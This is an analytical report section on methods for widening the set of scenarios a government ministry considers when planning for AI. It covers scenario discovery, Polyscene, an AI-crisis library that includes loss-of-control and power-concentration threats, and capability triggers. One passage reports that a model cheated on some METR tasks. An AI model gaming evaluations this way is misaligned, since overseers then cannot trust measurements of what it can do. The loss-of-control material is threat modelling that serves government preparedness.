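In the table, "good" means several randomised tests against real events. "Fair" means controlled tests on narrower tasks, or field evidence that can't establish cause. "Weak" means little direct evidence that the method makes judgements more accurate.

| Method | Bias it addresses | Main result | Tested on long-range or unprecedented events? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
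| Probability training | Overconfidence, neglect of past cases | Brier scores 6 to 12% better, though Hauenstein and colleagues dispute the cause | No | Good |
| Scenario training | Too few possibilities, too much predicted change | 11% better in one year; no better than probability training | No | Fair |
| Reference classes | Optimism about cost and time | UK overruns of 38% before and 5% after | Long projects of familiar kinds | Fair |
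| Considering the opposite | Anchoring | Car experts relied less on a suggested price | No | Fair |
| Premortem | Overconfidence in a plan, missed risks | More hidden risks found than by brainstorming; no clear gain over imagining the worst case | Partly, with surprises from a past project | Fair |
| One-off bias training | The biases taught, including anchoring | Bias on questionnaires down by roughly a fifth to a third | No | Fair for questionnaires, weak for forecasts |
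| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Favouring one explanation | Slightly less accurate than no method | No | Fair, and unfavourable |
| Estimates before discussion | Following the first speaker | Teams beat individuals, but nobody in those tests varied the order | No | Weak |
| Several partitions | Partition dependence | Exposes the bias; averaging the answers leaves an error | No | Fair for detection, weak for correction |
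| Interior additivity | Partition dependence | Little or no partition dependence left in one experiment | No | Weak |
| Outside forecasts | Errors the whole group shares | Specialists better on nuclear proliferation, not on borders | Yes, up to 25 years, for slow changes | Fair |

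## Changing how the scenario set is built

Training and outside forecasts improve people's estimates for the futures they are shown, but officials can't weigh a future that nobody included in the set. Planners have therefore also proposed ways to change which futures are included. Most of these proposals are older than the debate about AI, and there is little evidence comparing them with an ordinary workshop.

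### More than two factors

Roth and colleagues drop the rule that a group must choose two axes. They turn each pole of an axis into a separate yes-or-no question and list every combination of answers. With this method, the ministry would ask three questions: is progress fast, do one or two firms control the best systems, and does one government control them? The third question covers a possibility that the ministry's access axis left out. The eight combinations of answers include fast progress under a government's control. The partnership between companies and the US government in Britain's Take-Off scenario fits the combination in which both kinds of control apply, though that combination may look contradictory.

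The list also contains a row in which every answer is no. Roth and colleagues call this the null scenario and use it as a reminder that the chosen factors may all be irrelevant. For example, a war or a debt crisis could shape the ministry's next ten years far more than AI does.

This method is meant to reduce narrow framing by letting a group see exactly which combinations it is leaving out. Roth and colleagues support it with a worked example rather than a test, and recommend it mainly where a two-by-two matrix looks too simple. It doesn't determine which futures to keep. British officials started with 32 combinations and the Centre for Future Generations with 512, and both had to cut the list to five.

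### Choosing the most diverse set

A computer can make that cut by looking for the futures that differ most from one another. Suppose the ministry adds a third factor to speed and access, namely whether change is smooth or contains a sudden break. For any two of the eight resulting futures, the computer counts the factors on which they differ. It then searches for four futures in which even the most similar pair differ as much as possible. Two sets tie for first place:

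| Speed and access | Path in set A | Path in set B |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, dispersed | Smooth | Sudden |
| Slow, concentrated | Sudden | Smooth |
| Fast, dispersed | Sudden | Smooth |
| Fast, concentrated | Smooth | Sudden |

Within each set, any two scenarios differ on two factors, and no set of four can make every pair differ on more. Both sets keep one scenario for each box of the ministry's old matrix, so the ministry doesn't have to write an extra one, but two of the four scenarios now contain a break.

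The method is meant to stop a group from voting for whatever feels familiar. But sets A and B are both maximally diverse, and only B contains a sudden take-off that leaves one or two firms in control, so officials who find that future far-fetched can still pick A. The method also measures only the diversity of the set, and evidence that such sets lead to better plans is hard to find.

### Scenario discovery

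Planners can also start from a policy and look for the futures in which it fails. David Groves and Robert Lempert described this approach, now called scenario discovery, in 2007 and applied it to long-term water planning in California. It has five steps:

1. Choose a policy and define failure.
2. Build a computer model of the policy's effects, and give each uncertain input a range.
3. Run the model thousands of times with different inputs.
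4. Use an algorithm to find a few simple conditions shared by most of the failures.
5. Write a scenario around those conditions.

Suppose the ministry runs a model of its retraining scheme 10,000 times, and the scheme fails in 2,000 runs. The algorithm finds that failures are concentrated in runs with an AI doubling time below six months and fewer than three suppliers. Both conditions hold in 1,800 runs, and the scheme fails in 1,500 of these. That is 75 per cent of all failures (1,500 ÷ 2,000) and 83 per cent of the runs that meet both conditions (1,500 ÷ 1,800). The ministry now has a reason to write a scenario with fast AI progress and few suppliers, even if nobody in the workshop finds it plausible.

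This works well against the tendency to choose comfortable futures, but it depends on the model. If the modellers assume that AI never doubles in less than a year, no number of runs will show what happens if it doubles in six months. The 20 per cent of runs that fail also don't mean a 20 per cent chance of failure, because the ministry chose the ranges to explore possibilities, not to match their likelihood.

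### Scenarios against forecasts

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Min Gong, Robert Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports one of the few experiments on whether scenarios change what people choose. Participants were asked to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. They all used a computer tool to explore a large number of options. The tool presented the uncertainty as scenarios to some participants and as forecasts to others.

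Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but those with scenarios more often picked strategies that performed well across the whole range of uncertainty, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

That is encouraging for a ministry that neglects extreme outcomes. But the experiment compared scenarios with forecasts, so it can't show that a diverse scenario set works better than one built from a two-by-two matrix. A robust strategy also isn't always the better choice. If the worst future is extremely unlikely, protecting against it may mean giving up too much in all the others.

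### Working backwards from extreme results

Wright and Goodwin would keep the workshop and change its questions. To challenge the group's frame, they suggest asking what the scenarios leave out, what they emphasise or play down, and whether competitors or customers would see the issue differently. They also propose building scenarios backwards, starting from the organisation's own objectives:

1. State an objective, and estimate the best and worst results that could occur.
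2. List what drives those results.
3. Make the range more extreme, and ask what could bring about the new best and worst results.
4. If the group finds an answer, widen the range again. If it doesn't, participants write down why the result is implausible.
5. Identify the drivers with the largest effect on the final range, and build the scenarios around them.

Suppose the ministry's objective is steady income tax revenue, and officials think the worst possible result is a 5 per cent fall over ten years. The facilitator asks what could cause a 20 per cent fall. Someone suggests that AI takes over most office work in three years and foreign companies collect the profits. The group reaches a fast, lopsided future by thinking about its own budget, without anyone having to propose a take-off.

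The fourth step is the weak point because the group stops when it runs out of plausible explanations, and testing for plausibility already filters out unusual futures. Written reasons help because an outsider can check them. The facilitator could also ask for "surprising" results, the only wording that produced more extreme values in the experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues.

Some events, such as a natural disaster or a malicious rumour, have no visible chain of causes leading from the present. Wright and Goodwin would handle these separately, as crisis managers do, by listing possible events and choosing ones that call for different responses. A ministry might prepare for both a week without its main AI supplier and a sudden leak of a dangerous model, because a plan for one would be little use in the other. They admit that nobody has worked out how many such crises are worth preparing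 for.

Their last proposal is to score each policy on three properties that don't depend on predicting the right future:

- **Flexibility:** can the ministry expand or shrink the policy later?
- **Diversification:** does it reduce dependence on one technology, supplier or group of customers?
- **Insurability:** can the ministry protect itself against the worst losses?

A retraining scheme with yearly budgets is more flexible than a new college, and contracts with three AI suppliers are more diversified than a contract with one. Insurance is harder to arrange because no insurer would cover a decade of lost income tax, though a government might instead hold shares in the companies that would gain.

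Wright and Goodwin illustrate their ideas with an invented London taxi firm and don't test them. There is some evidence for a related technique. Wright and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment in which some groups appointed devil's advocates or debated opposing plans, while others sought consensus. Participants in the adversarial groups rated both the results and the questioning of assumptions more highly. This is weak evidence that they made better decisions, because people who have just argued vigorously may well overrate what the argument achieved.

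Wright and colleagues also describe a survey method that could keep ideas a vote would discard. Insiders and well-informed outsiders first name factors that might affect the organisation, then everyone rates every factor for impact and uncertainty. A factor counts as a weak signal if only a few people named it but most rate it high on both. It counts as a blind spot if outsiders rate it much higher than insiders do. The twelve different breaks that the ministry's officials lost in their vote would all at least reach the rating round.

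### Sampling AI crises by declared axes

For AI, the most developed proposal comes from Mengesha and colleagues. They think bias in a scenario set may be unavoidable, so planners should declare it in advance. They chose four classes of threat and fixed three two-way axes for each:

| Threat class | What varies |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Whether the AI capability is concentrated; whether the harm is tangible; whether AI has repeatedly improved itself |
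| Power concentration | Whether somebody intends the outcome; whether the actor has legitimate authority; whether AI acts without human approval |
| AI and biology | Intention; legitimacy; concentration |
| AI and cyberattacks | Intention; concentration; whether AI acts without human approval |

Three axes give eight combinations per class and 32 in all. The team looked for a scenario for each combination and kept the most severe when several fit. This should keep the most discussed current threat from dominating the set.

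The coverage isn't complete. The team counts 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another, so at least three of the 32 combinations must be empty. No axis measures speed directly, and the closest one, repeated self-improvement, varies only within loss of control. Every future in the power-concentration class is lopsided, but the axes for that class don't distinguish a seizure of power within a year from a monopoly that takes twenty years to form. The team also preferred scenarios with clear trigger events or tangible harms, which makes gradual monopolies even less likely to be included.

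Raters next assess the capabilities a government would need in each scenario. A capability combines an action with a target, such as cutting off an AI system already in use. Raters ask whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its harmful side effects on three-point scales.

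A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. Under a "no-regret" rule, it counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without severe side effects. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under this rule and most of the others. Under a stricter rule, it counts only scenarios in which the capability changes the course of the crisis. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while cutting off a deployed system qualified in 32 per cent, the highest share. A government that wanted only broadly useful capabilities might neglect the one most likely to stop a disaster.

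The team also estimated the gap between what each type of crisis demands and what a government could improvise. The gap was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for power concentration, compared with 38 per cent for biology and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. These figures come from a pilot in which the team itself rated 13 of its 65 capabilities, so they illustrate the method's output and shouldn't guide what governments buy. Nobody has compared the results with those from a hand-picked set of scenarios.

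Mengesha and colleagues weighted every scenario equally, but they recognise that this isn't neutral. The mix of scenarios in the library determines how much each kind of threat counts. If they split one cyberattack scenario into two similar ones, the capabilities needed to stop it would rise in the ranking without any new evidence, much as splitting a box in the ministry's matrix raises the probability people assign to it.

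### Polyscene

Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, use a computer to search for scenarios. An analyst first writes a model of the subject that specifies the actors, what they want, and what each can do under which conditions. The analyst also sets a limit on the number of events and chooses the drivers, which are the outcomes that distinguish one scenario from another. The program returns one story for every combination of drivers that the actors can bring about within the limit.

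It excludes stories in which actors have no reason for what they do, events are unconnected, nothing the organisation cares about changes, or the outcome is the expected one. To counter anchoring and tunnel vision, it doesn't rank the rest by likelihood, so a familiar future has no advantage over a strange one.

Abdelwahed and colleagues tried the program on conflicts between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. They set the starting point at 1 January 2021, used news data from before that date, and allowed five events per story. The program produced eight scenarios, which together included wars between five of the fifteen pairs of countries. By January 2026, three of those five pairs had exchanged strikes (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten had.

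Random choice is too easy a standard for judging the program, even though five pairs picked at random would have had only about a 2 per cent chance (10 ÷ 455) of including all three wars. The news data already marked seven pairs as tense or hostile, and all three wars were among them. Anyone could have listed those seven without the program. The program's contribution was to drop two of them, Russia–Israel and China–United States.

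Abdelwahed and colleagues also built the model after the wars had happened. They present the result as an illustration, not a standalone test, and didn't compare it with a human workshop. The stories can be odd even when the outcome is right. In the story that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first appeals to Iran for support.

In a second trial, on shipping routes, the program found that container lines might divert from the Suez Canal, as they did from December 2023. It didn't find that European factories would stop work for lack of parts, as several did the next month, because that outcome took more than five events to reach in the model. For the Panama Canal, it couldn't find that a shipping company would move cargo by rail, because the model contained no railway.

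Both problems would matter for AI. An analyst who doesn't include a new training method among the possible events will never see a story that contains one. The limit on events also favours short, dramatic stories. A company might seize the lead in five steps, while a monopoly built from thirty small takeovers would need a much higher limit. In the conflict trial, raising the limit from five events to seven increased the number of outcomes from eight to eleven, but required more and more time and memory.

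### The price of a larger set

A ministry that tests 20 policies against four scenarios has to make 80 judgements. If it tests them against all 32 combinations of five factors, it has to make 640, or 2,560 if it also scores each policy on four objectives. Mengesha and colleagues face 1,820 capability-scenario pairs, with up to five ratings for each, and call expert time their main bottleneck. Wright and colleagues report the same burden in attempts to score strategies formally across scenarios. One suggested remedy is to rank strategies instead of scoring them.

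Analysts could work with the large set and show ministers only the four or five futures in which policies failed. That would keep the exercise usable, but a small group of people would again be choosing the scenarios. Even good scenarios don't guarantee action. Wright and colleagues describe a project in which senior members of several organisations accepted personal responsibility for a list of actions. Months later, there was little or no sign that they had followed up.

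Adding factors doesn't remove partition dependence either. If speed has two outcomes, half of the combinations are fast however many other factors the ministry adds, so estimates are still pulled towards a 50 per cent chance of fast progress.

With all of these methods, somebody still has to choose the factors, the range of a model's inputs or the actions an actor can take. Mengesha and colleagues accept that a different team would have drawn a different set of possibilities. But outsiders can see a declared axis and object to it, which they can't do with an idea nobody mentioned in a workshop.

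### Triggers for changing the plan

A ministry can plan for the early arrival of AGI without deciding today which future to expect. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to write contingency plans for that case and to agree in advance on observable events that would make them reassess. Their examples include AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. After either event, planners should revise any scenario that assumes slow progress.

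They also argue that different decisions call for different evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, while changes to employment policy can wait until AI affects jobs. This advice is meant to counter the appeal of comfortable futures and the habit of putting off unpleasant decisions, but it has not been tested.

Whether a trigger works depends on how long the response takes. Suppose the ministry wants safeguards in place before AI can do a year's work, or 2,000 hours, and the length of task AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, as in METR's recent results. If the safeguards take a year to set up, that length will grow about tenfold before they are ready, so the trigger has to be 200 hours. AI that can do a working week's task would reach that level in a little over eight months. If the safeguards take three years, the length will grow about a thousandfold, so the trigger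 has to be two hours. The best systems had already passed two hours by January 2026.

Even the 200-hour trigger leaves no margin for error. If progress then sped up and the doubling time fell to two months, the ministry would have less than seven months instead of twelve. If it checked only once a year, it could lose all of that time before noticing that AI had passed the trigger. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if very capable AI arrives in the late 2020s, and they recommend tracking several indicators in real time. No schedule of checks would help with a fiftyfold jump in a single month, because it could pass the trigger and the danger point at once.

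People also have to agree that the event has happened. Whether the model that cheated on some of METR's tasks met a 200-hour trigger depended on how METR counted the cheating. The trigger about AI research is no clearer, because AI can write most of a laboratory's code while people are still involved in most of the changes, as at Google DeepMind in October 2026. The laboratories hold most of the relevant data, and Sarma and colleagues expect that competition and fear of regulation could make the laboratories reluctant to share it.

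AI developers already use similar triggers in their safety policies, promising certain measures if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the thresholds differ substantially between companies and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

A trigger taken from a single story can also give false comfort. Wright and colleagues explain that many chains of events can lead to the same future, so an organisation that watches for the first event in one chain may miss all the others. A ministry that expects concentration to follow a technical leap might monitor AI research closely and overlook a company that is buying its rivals. Working backwards from the feared result gives a better list of things to watch, which for concentration would include mergers, market shares and control of chip supplies.

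For fast outcomes, the most useful change is to shorten the response time. If parliament passes emergency powers in advance and the ministry trains the staff who would use them, a trigger only has to start an existing plan. With a response time of one month, AI would improve by about 21 per cent before the safeguards took effect, and the trigger could be set at about 1,650 hours instead of two hours.
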